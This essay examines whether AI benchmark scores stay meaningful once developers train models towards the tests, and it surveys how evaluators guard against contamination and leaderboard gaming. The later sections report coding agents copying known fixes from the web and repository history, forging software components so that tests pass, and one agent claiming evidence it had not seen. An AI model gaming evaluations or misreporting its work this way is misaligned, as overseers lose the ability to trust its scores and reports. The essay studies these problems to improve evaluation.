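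In an invented example, a model divides its effort between solving a problem (x) and presenting the answer (y), and x + y can't exceed 1. The true reward is x, but the proxy reward is x + 2y. Starting from zero, training that follows the steepest increase in the proxy raises both x and y, with y growing twice as fast. The true reward therefore rises too, until x + y reaches 1 at x = 1/3 and y = 2/3. After that, the proxy can rise only if the model shifts effort from solving to presentation. If training continues, the proxy rises from 1.67 to 2 and the true reward falls from 1/3 to 0.

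With a proxy of x + 0.5y, the true reward would never fall. The model would reach its effort limit at x = 2/3, and could then best raise the proxy by shifting effort from presentation to solving. Karwowski and colleagues treat the two rewards as directions in a space of possible behaviour and measure the angle between them. The smaller the angle, the less likely training is to start lowering the true reward when it reaches the limit of possible behaviour.

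They tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares in which an agent collects rewards as it moves. For each world they generated a random true reward, then made a series of proxies by mixing it with a second random reward in different proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate for language models, but it does show that the popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong, because even heavy optimization of an imperfect target often does no harm.

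Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. If the designer knows the largest possible angle between the two rewards, training can stop as soon as the proxy is rising too slowly to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. In the effort example, it would stop training at x = 1/3, although x = 1 is possible. A developer can't work out the angle from a benchmark score alone, and would need some other measurement of the true goal, such as expert judgement.

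### Ability plus a benchmark-specific gain

For an evaluator, the practical question is how much of a lead to believe. A simple model gives an answer:

score = ability + gain.

The gain is whatever raises the score on this benchmark without improving the underlying ability, such as recalled answers or practice with the format. Suppose that both terms follow a normal distribution across models, independently of each other, and that their standard deviations are A for ability and G for the gain. Then

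expected lead in ability = lead in score × A² / (A² + G²).

If A is 10 points and G is 5, the fraction is 100/125, and a 10-point lead predicts 8 points of ability. If G is 15, the fraction is 100/325, and the same lead predicts about 3 points:

| Standard deviation of the gain (G) | Expected lead in ability from a 10-point lead in score | Chance that the leader really is more able |
|---|---|---|
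| 0 | 10 points | 100% |
| 5 | 8 points | 90% |
| 10 | 5 points | 69% |
| 15 | 3 points | 60% |

The formula does not include the average gain. If training on similar tasks raises every model's score by 15 points, a model with an ability of 60 will score 75, but the gaps between models and their ranking will stay the same. Targeted training harms comparisons between models only to the extent that some models gain more than others. Premise 4 can therefore be true when a score is used to measure one model's ability, but nearly false when scores are used to compare two models.

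Nobody has measured G for the leading models. Gains were clearly unequal among earlier open models, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the newer ones lost their advantage over the older ones once all had the same practice. Developers that released models in the same month may have prepared them to a more similar degree, especially if they bought training environments from the same sellers. Exclusive contracts with sellers would make their preparation less similar.

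The model also makes assumptions that can fail, such as that scores have no upper limit. On a benchmark with a maximum score of 100, two AI models with abilities of 80 and 90 that both gain 15 points would score 95 and 100, so the lead would shrink from 10 points to 5. With further equal gains, both would score 100 and the benchmark would no longer separate them.

Ability and gain may not be independent either. A rich developer can afford both a better model and more training environments, while a developer with a weaker model may have more reason to target a benchmark. With A = 10 and G = 15, a 10-point lead in score predicts a 3.7-point lead in ability if the correlation is +0.5, but only a 1.4-point lead if it is −0.5. If the correlation is below about −0.67, the model with the higher score is probably the less able one.

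The normal distribution is another weak point, because it makes very large gains extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure differs greatly from the goal, which is described by the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful, and long tails make the strong one more likely.

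A variation on the example shows why large discrepancies matter so much. Suppose G is 5, except that one model in 20 has memorized part of the test and gets an extra 40 points. The table compares models with a typical model that has not memorized anything:

| Score above the typical model | Chance that the model memorized | Expected ability above the typical model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.2% | 8 points |
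| 20 points | 5% | 14 points |
| 30 points | 56% | 6 points |
| 40 points | 97% | 1 point |

A higher score is better evidence of ability up to a point. Beyond that, it is mainly evidence of memorization, and an evaluator who picks the highest-scoring model will do worse than one who picks a model that scores 20 points above the typical model.

The last assumption is that training does not change ability. Practice on similar tasks can also teach a skill, as it did with the factory puzzles, and the part of the improvement that carries over to other tasks counts towards the ability term. How much carries over depends on how broadly one defines the ability. Getting better at competition problems counts fully as ability at competition mathematics, but perhaps only slightly as ability at mathematical research.

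### Hardt's case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by distinguishing scores from rankings. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do. In an essay of the same name, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and points out that they guided decades of progress even though researchers ignored the statistical advice to lock test sets away.

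His explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't. The main evidence comes from image recognition. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, as on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a harder test, in which researchers built a dataset called ImageNot that matched ImageNet only in size and number of classes. People had carefully curated ImageNet, whereas a program chose ImageNot's pictures from the web by the text around them. Well-known model designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and each design's relative improvement over earlier ones was also the same.

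If thousands of people keep adjusting their models to improve a score on the same test, the winner may simply be the model that suits those particular items. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for this in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants see their public score after every submission, while their private score, which decides the winner, stays hidden until the end. If contestants had fitted their models to the public items, their scores should have dropped on the private ones.

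Public and private scores hardly diverged, even in a competition with more than 35,000 submissions. In the four largest competitions scored on accuracy, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point among the top tenth of submissions. Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps, but their test sets were very small or, in one case, split into public and private parts that differed systematically.

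*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation for why reusing a test set inflates scores less than it could. In the worst case, someone who uses earlier results to choose each new model can inflate a score by about √(k/n) after testing k models on n items. For 1,000 models and ImageNet's 50,000 test images, that is about 14 percentage points. Such a large effect requires models that make very different mistakes, so that some of them happen to suit the test. But on average, two models from a set of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Choosing the best of such similar models inflates the score less.

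### From repeated testing to training on similar tasks

These results do not apply directly to reinforcement learning on lookalike tasks. Roelofs and colleagues measured only what they call adaptive overfitting, which comes from reusing the test itself. Training on lookalike tasks would raise the public and private Kaggle scores alike, so comparing the two could not have detected the gain.

Each Kaggle competition gave contestants a training set of the same kind as the test, and so did ImageNet. In the ability-plus-gain model, everyone had about the same opportunity to gain, so rankings survived. The ImageNot result also depends on equal preparation. The researchers trained each design from scratch on the new dataset and showed that the ranking of designs carries over when each gets the same new training. Finished language models may not be equally prepared for a test, because each developer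 chooses how to train its own.

Hardt argues in his essay that current models may have encountered very different amounts of material similar to a test, so "a worse model may have simply crammed better for the test." He recommends giving every model the same practice before the test, a method he developed with colleagues. According to Quanta Magazine's October 2026 profile, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, Hardt considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable."

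Even the reassuring result about repeated testing may not apply to some current benchmarks, because they have so few questions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting, but AIME 2024 has 30 and HumanEval has 164. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 50%, and reports the best result from one attempt per question. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the reported score will be about 17 points too high on 30 questions, but only 0.9 points too high on 10,000. If the versions agree on 85% of the questions, the error on the 30-question test falls to about 9 points, which is still too large for the test to be safely reused in this way.

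Hardt also sees a problem with rankings that combine many tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. Between the two, A has the better average rank. Now add two weak models that lose to both on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead although neither model's results have changed. Anyone who relies on rankings because scores are inflated therefore needs to know how the ranking was made, even though developers' training doesn't cause this instability.

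### Do different benchmarks still agree?

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which we would not expect if training raised scores one benchmark at a time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Under the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks would put about 80% of pairs of models in the same order if they were in the same category, and about 75% if they were in different ones.

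Zhang and colleagues describe a similar amount of agreement as a problem. They write that benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they are meant to measure similar skills, and the benchmarks in their study agreed on 76% of pairs of models before any extra practice. That is enough to show that the benchmarks have something in common, but it is poor guidance for a customer choosing between two particular models.

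People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this by a common factor called *g*, for general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same analysis to 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025. He could compare eight benchmarks in pairs, and all 28 correlations were positive.

Epoch AI uses this pattern to build its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's place on the scale to its expected score. A steep curve means the benchmark separates models only over a narrow range and will probably saturate quickly. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes 39 benchmarks. One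 dimension dominates the scores, but removing it leaves a smaller pattern, which Epoch named after Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same overall score can therefore have different strengths.

The correlations are weaker evidence of a common ability than they look, because they mix models from different years. Epoch warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose half the models are old and half are new, and every new model beats every old one on two benchmarks. Even if the two benchmarks' rankings within each generation are unrelated, the overall rank correlation will be 0.75, which is higher than Epoch's figure for different categories. A better test would use only models released within a few months of one another, since customers choose between those.

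A common factor might also partly reflect targeted training. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that Epoch's index measures a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, which isn't necessarily the same as general capability. Developers know the popular benchmarks when they build their models. If a developer buys environments for maths, coding and office work, its scores will rise together, and a statistical analysis will attribute the rise to the common factor. The ability-plus-gain model has the same limitation when gains are correlated across tests, because averaging over more benchmarks no longer cancels out the gains.

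The *ADELE technical blog*, by a team that develops an alternative method, objects to any use of factor analysis to extract abilities from scores. The team instead defines a moderate number of basic abilities in advance. This makes it easier to describe an uneven model, such as one strong at reasoning but weak at another ability, though it does not remove the effect of targeted training on the scores.

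The training experiments on small models also suggest that ability is broad but uneven, since gains from maths carried over only weakly to other subjects and to less similar problems. These results and the correlations make it unlikely that high scores come only from tricks for particular tests. But models could still have the spikes that Karpathy describes, especially on tasks that no popular benchmark resembles. Correlations between benchmarks also can't show how well any of them predicts performance at work, because they only compare benchmarks with each other.

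### Which claims a score can support

Whether a score is still meaningful depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, base their account on construct validity, a concept from psychology for the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion rather than of the test. A measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A:

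M and A → I.

They recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the assumptions it requires, gathering evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) also recommends that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, prepare for contamination and justify the test's construct validity.

Applied to a benchmark that developers train towards, this gives a ladder of claims. Each needs its own assumptions, and training on exact items affects it differently from training on lookalikes:

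| Claim | What must also be true | After training on the exact items | After training on lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes these items | The checker marks correctly | Intact | Intact |
| It would pass new items of the same kind | The items are a large, fair sample and independent of the model | Unsupported | Intact |
| It is better than another model | Both had similar preparation | Unsupported if only one trained on them | Weaker if one practised more |
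| It has the general ability | The items represent that ability, and other tests of it agree | Unsupported | Weaker |
| It will be useful at work | A better score leads to better results in the job | Unsupported | Weaker or stronger, depending on the tasks |

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the assumptions behind the claim about new items internal validity. Training on a benchmark's exact items violates the assumption that the test is independent of the model, but training on similar items does not. After training on similar items, a score can therefore still accurately estimate how the model will do on new questions of the same kind. It can also mislead, because people usually want to know about something broader.

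Training on problems that resemble a benchmark's first weakens the inference from the level of a score to a general ability. That inference requires the items to represent the whole ability (content validity) and the result to hold on other relevant tests (external validity). When nobody trained for a particular set of maths problems, a score of 80% suggested skill at many other kinds of mathematics. If developers train models on that kind of problem, a model with the same general skill can reach 80% more easily, even if all developers do this equally. Comparisons with people also become less reliable, because human test-takers have rarely worked through thousands of problems designed to resemble the test.

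Comparisons between models are more robust than individual scores, since equal gains from training towards a benchmark cancel out. They become unreliable when preparation is unequal or leads are small. A two-point lead between models from different developers could easily come from one having trained more on similar tasks, but a 30-point lead on several unrelated benchmarks would be hard to explain that way. Comparisons between successive models from one developer are not necessarily safer, because the developer may have bought many more training environments between releases.

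Even before developers trained for benchmarks, scores were weak evidence that a model would be useful at work. That claim requires what Freiesleben and Zezulka call consequential validity. In their example, a government can use WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts, to choose a forecasting system only if better scores lead to better decisions. A system with a small average error could still be a bad choice if it misses the rare storms that matter most. Similarly, a coding benchmark that checks only whether tests pass doesn't measure whether other programmers can maintain the code.

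Koyejo makes the same distinction in *Compass and certificate*, arguing that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. In his view, researchers who say benchmarks have driven a decade of progress and policy experts who say scores certify almost nothing are both right, because they are talking about different uses of the same number.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, and every model did badly. Some researchers then considered whether such events are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that researchers would first have to rule out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information. A language model may likewise score low because the benchmark's format is unfamiliar.

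Training a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's can make it more useful if those tasks also resemble the real work. A model that has practised on thousands of simulated expense reports may score much higher on a benchmark of office work than its general ability would suggest. It will still help a company file its expense reports if they resemble the ones in training.

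## How evaluators guard against training on their tests

Evaluators try to keep a benchmark's items out of training data and to stop developers from tuning models through repeated attempts at the same test. They also worry about training on tasks similar to those in the test, although few of their safeguards address this. Agents with internet access pose a newer problem because they can look up answers during the test.

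### Canary strings and filters

A canary string is a long random string that a benchmark's makers put in each of their files, with a request not to train on the files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks published in 2022, helped make the practice common.

The string can also reveal a leak. It is as hard to guess as one of the 128-bit keys in the invented benchmark, so a model that can recite it has trained on text that contained it. But that text may have been only a web page about the canary, and a model that can't recite the string may still have trained on the questions.

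Canaries fail when someone copies a question into a forum post without the string. They also depend on developers to search their training data for the string properly. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data.

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended password-protecting published test files and strictly filtering training data by canary string. A password stops web crawlers, but benchmark makers usually publish it next to the file so that other researchers can use the test. Neither measure could have protected SWE-bench Verified, because its solutions were on GitHub before the benchmark existed.

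Some developers also search for copies of benchmark questions that have lost their canary. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic's safety and testing report on the model, describes filters for exact and approximate copies. Anthropic still warned that leaked answers might have raised the model's score on AIME 2025.

Outsiders have to take such filtering on trust. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024, notes that when developers do not disclose their training data, it is hard to establish what a model was trained on or to distinguish memorization from generalization.

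### Private questions and who can see them

An evaluator who keeps the questions private does not need developers to filter their training data. But testing a commercial model means sending the questions over the internet to its developer's servers. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, therefore keeps some puzzles more private than others. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, it published 120 evaluation puzzles, kept 120 "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and kept another 120 fully private for a Kaggle contest in which entries ran offline.

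Anyone who runs a private test on a closed model must trust the company not to keep the questions. Models with published weights (the learned parameters) are easier to test safely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original maths problems that take specialists hours or days, led to a dispute about OpenAI's access to it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. OpenAI had agreed verbally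 not to train on the problems.

The holdout was to contain 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued for a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

Romer's objection has some merit, because a developer can train on questions without an answer key. Wang and Heckel did this by rewarding a model for its own most common answer, and a company could also pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either. Comparing scores on the holdout and the other 250 problems could reveal memorized solutions, but only if memorization had a large effect. For a model that scores about 40%, the two scores would have to differ by about 15 percentage points to be significant at the usual 95% level.

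Keeping a benchmark private also makes its mistakes harder to find, since few people can check the questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The new version has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset.

### Repeated testing and the Ladder

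Each score that an evaluator reports reveals a little information about the hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a contestant could exploit this without studying the problem. Suppose a contest has 4,000 hidden yes/no answers. The contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each set kept is slightly better than chance on these questions, and the vote combines their small advantages. The combined answers would score about 61% on the hidden questions but only 50% on any others.

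Their defence, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it is clearly better than the contestant's previous best:

1. The organizer chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. The program works out the error rate of each new submission on the hidden answers.
3. If the error rate is more than one step below the best rate shown so far, the program rounds it to the nearest step and shows it.
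4. Otherwise, the program shows the old best rate again.

For example, a contestant might see the following:

| Submission | True error rate on the hidden answers | Rate needed for a new result | Rate shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | any | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | below 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | below 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.2% | below 28% | 29% |

The contestant can't tell that the second submission beat the first, or that the fourth beat the third. This removes most of the small fluctuations that the voting trick needs. Each new record also makes the next one less likely, so a series of random guesses produces few records.

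With k submissions and n hidden answers, the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows in proportion to

√(k / n),

while the Ladder's error is at most in proportion to

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

If submissions rise from 1,000 to 100,000 on a test with 4,000 answers, the first expression becomes ten times as large and the second grows by about 9%. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later added randomness to the method, which made the error shrink faster with the test size n, as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

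Choosing a good step size in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets it automatically. This version requires a new submission to beat the previous best by more than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the two. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, the rankings hardly changed, so honest contestants would have lost little.

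Contestants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so maintaining the same accuracy with ten accounts takes about ten times as many items as with one.

The greater difficulty for language models is that the Ladder works only if someone controls every submission. Developers can run a public benchmark on their own computers as often as they like and publish only the best result. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites research showing that companies tested up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, before releasing one. If 27 equally good versions scored around 80% on a 500-question test, the best result would be up to 3.6 points too high on average.

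### New and generated questions

A model can't have memorized a question that didn't exist when its training ended. LiveCodeBench, introduced in 2024, collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. LiveCodeBench found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems published after the models' release. The later problems could also have been harder, but then other models' scores should drop too.

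LiveBench relies on the same idea, and SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench apply it to software repairs by continually collecting recent problems from public projects.

New questions go out of date quickly because the next model may train on them. Recent batches also tend to be small, and a score of 60% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A new question may still require a familiar method, since people who write exams and contests reuse ideas.

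A program can supply new questions faster. Wu and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems to rule out memorized answers in their experiments with random rewards. But anyone who has the generator can also make as much training material as they want, as DeepSeek did with its generated logic problems. A generator protects the individual items, but it also makes the benchmark an excellent training environment.

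Evaluators can also generate new versions of existing tests. Some tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long software projects, use public test suites whose expected outputs an agent could copy into its program. The benchmark therefore also runs altered tests, which a program that had only copied the published outputs would fail. For example, the altered tests for software that works with the cryptocurrency network Ethereum use different account balances and limits on computation.

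### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji propose combining several guards in an occasional exam modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organizers would announce the rules in advance but keep even the types of task secret. Developers would commit to a final version of each model before the exam, and the organizers would run every model with the same software and the same limits on time, output and tools. They would then publish the tasks, the scoring code and the results.

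The organizers would publish a hash of the encrypted exam beforehand to show that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the models. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. Task writers could not enter models in the same exam unless strict rules kept them away from the sealed material.

Unlike an ordinary private test, an exam with secret task types would make it harder for developers to train on similar tasks. Developers would not know whether the exam would test reasoning, extracting information or something else, and Cruz and Aji want this to make them prepare broadly. But developers could train on earlier exams once these were public, and after several years they might guess the task types fairly well.

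Closed models would also remain hard to verify. A developer could hand over an open model as a file, but would only promise to keep the same version of a closed model running on its servers. Each exam would need a new set of good tasks, so scores would be expensive to produce, and evaluators could not update them between exams.

### Signs that a model has seen the test

When prevention fails, evaluators can look for signs that a model remembers the tasks. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified by having one model question others about the tasks. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used human experts instead. They gave a model a task's ID and a few facts from its description, revealed more in each round, and noted any correct details the model added that they had not yet revealed.

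For each model, more than 65% of the benchmark's tasks showed signs of leakage. That figure probably includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function, which a knowledgeable programmer might guess. But for more than 18% of tasks, the model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests, which is much harder to explain as a guess. Neither figure shows how often models use recalled material when they are evaluated.

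Another method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in random orders. If the probability is much higher, the model has probably trained on the benchmark's file. This works only when the evaluator can see the model's probabilities, and it misses questions that reached the training data separately.

Evaluators can check how much recall affects a score by writing a new version of an old test. In 2024 researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of school maths problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Cruz and Aji report that accuracy fell by up to 13% for models in the Phi and Mistral families. A later version of the GSM1k study put the largest drop at 8%, and the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

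Small effects are hard to detect this way. If a model scores about 80% on two tests of 1,000 questions each, a difference of less than about 3.5 points could easily be chance. The twin may also be slightly easier or harder than the original.

Evaluators can alter existing test items instead of writing new ones. Chen and colleagues disguised the software projects in SWE-bench Verified but kept the same bugs to fix. They reworded the descriptions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. They also replaced names throughout each project, for example changing `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`.

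The disguise lowered the four tested models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Changing the names had the largest effect of any single alteration. The agents also needed more actions, and they used over 80% of the extra ones to explore the project.

Strange names could make even an unfamiliar project harder to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised tasks from March 2026, which were newer than the models. The agents again did more work, but their success rate did not fall. This suggests that the drop on SWE-bench Verified came mainly from lost familiarity.

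However, a model can be familiar with a project without recalling a specific fix. A programmer who had used Django for years would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it, and employers value that kind of experience. The method can also miss recall, because a model may recognize the fault despite the new names.

### Reviewing how the model got its answer

Evaluators can read an agent's transcript, the record of its actions, to see whether it looked up the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain did this for the coding-tool company Cursor. He used a language model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro, without showing it which had passed. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

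In 57% of all attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's own records of past changes, which included changes made after the fault. Jain then removed these records, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again:

| Model | Normal test | Restricted test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

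The score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by less than a point.

These results also show that copying can affect the score less than its frequency suggests. About 401 of Opus 4.8's 637 passes involved a copied fix, but the model had only about 103 fewer passes in the restricted test. If the passes without copying were unaffected, it could still solve roughly three-quarters of the tasks on which it had copied. It may have remembered some of those fixes from training, which a transcript review can easily miss if the model doesn't mention it.

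Cursor sells a coding product and prefers its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, and others found the same weakness. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), the company Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the answer from the project's records in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. Restricting access barely changed Opus 4.6's score in Jain's test, so the model could probably solve most of those tasks without the records.

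A transcript can also show that a model passed without properly solving the task, even though it did not cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify an item on an online list of artworks. The page it fetched contained only the introduction, but the agent claimed that the article directly confirmed its answer, so it had probably made up the evidence.

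Readers also need to know the prompts, tools and number of attempts behind a score to interpret it. In Jain's tests, an instruction to keep working without stopping led to more cheating attempts. Epoch AI could not fully explain why its FrontierMath results differed from OpenAI's. It suggested that OpenAI might have used better tools or more computing power, or that the difference might have come from testing on 180 problems instead of 290.

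### SWE-Bench Pro since February 2026

SWE-Bench Pro shows how quickly a replacement benchmark can develop the same problems as the one it replaced. OpenAI recommended the benchmark's public tasks in February 2026 because its probes had found fewer signs of memorization there than in SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would also track the benchmark on its public dashboard.

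OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to the company's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents then investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers reviewed each task separately. The engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The benchmark is also not among the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' current index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

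In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) published a repaired version of the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The team came from Scale AI, which made the original, and the AI company Reflection AI. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific changes were to the files that controlled grading, such as running fewer irrelevant tests, so the 480 repaired or discarded tasks had not necessarily all been giving wrong results.

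One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the tests expected "Sample", but agents following the instructions reported "Sample.app". No system had solved the original version. After the team added a sentence about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems in that comparison solved it.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. When they changed an instruction, another engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a program from the new version. The team kept the change only if that program passed the hidden tests. They did not weaken any tests to fit the instructions, because that would have changed what the benchmark measured.

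They also cut off the agents' internet access, except for the connection to the model itself. In an earlier check, a leading model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, about two-thirds, which is close to the share in Jain's experiment.

Some agents then forged software components that they could not download, and the forgeries passed when the checker ran in the agent's own workspace. The team therefore copied only the agent's changes to the project into a clean workspace and ran the tests there. The forgeries failed those tests.

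Once the tasks and grading were repaired, the benchmark turned out to be nearly saturated:

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks. The full set can still compare weaker models, and Dan and colleagues suggest using it to catch faults in new agent products. Some models' scores differ more on the 51 hard tasks, but the team chose those tasks partly because several families of models had failed them. The hard tasks also do not reliably distinguish the top four systems.

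These results support the prediction that a popular, checkable benchmark will saturate. They do not show how much of the score comes from skill, because the projects and their fixes were public before the models' release. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions stop agents from looking up solutions during the test but not from recalling solutions seen in training.

### Why lookalikes get past these guards

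Evaluators can keep a model from training on their exact questions and answers by keeping them secret or writing new ones. But developers can still train it on similar questions. To do so, they need to know only the test's subject and format, which evaluators have to describe if anyone is to understand the score. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, reinforcement learning on practice questions raised the MATH score as much as reinforcement learning on the test questions did. This may be one reason why Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, although their sample of private ones was very small.

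| Guard | Against leaked items | Against tuning by repeated testing | Against lookalikes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary strings and passwords | Partly | No | No | Developers must cooperate |
| Private questions | Yes | Partly | No | Closed models' developers receive the questions |
| The Ladder | No | Yes | No | Someone must control all submissions |
| New questions | Yes, at first | Yes, at first | No | Small batches that soon go out of date |
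| Sealed exam | Yes | Yes | Partly | Expensive, and works once per set of tasks |
| Probes, twins and altered items | Detect some cases | No | No | Small effects are hard to see |
| Equal practice before the test | No | No | Partly | May even out real differences in skill |

Whether training on lookalikes is cheating depends partly on how close they are to the test. Changing 48 to 52 in the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips produces little more than a copy. A developer needs the original problem to do this, so keeping the test private prevents it. Training on thousands of independently written word problems, however, may teach the model arithmetic that is useful elsewhere. Most people would call that studying the subject, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also accept this kind of training.

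The strongest objection to training on tasks that imitate a benchmark is that it makes the score weaker evidence of the broader ability the benchmark is named after. A developer who trained a model on 500 purchased tasks in the style of SWE-Bench Pro would mislead customers by advertising the resulting score as evidence of general programming ability without disclosing that training.

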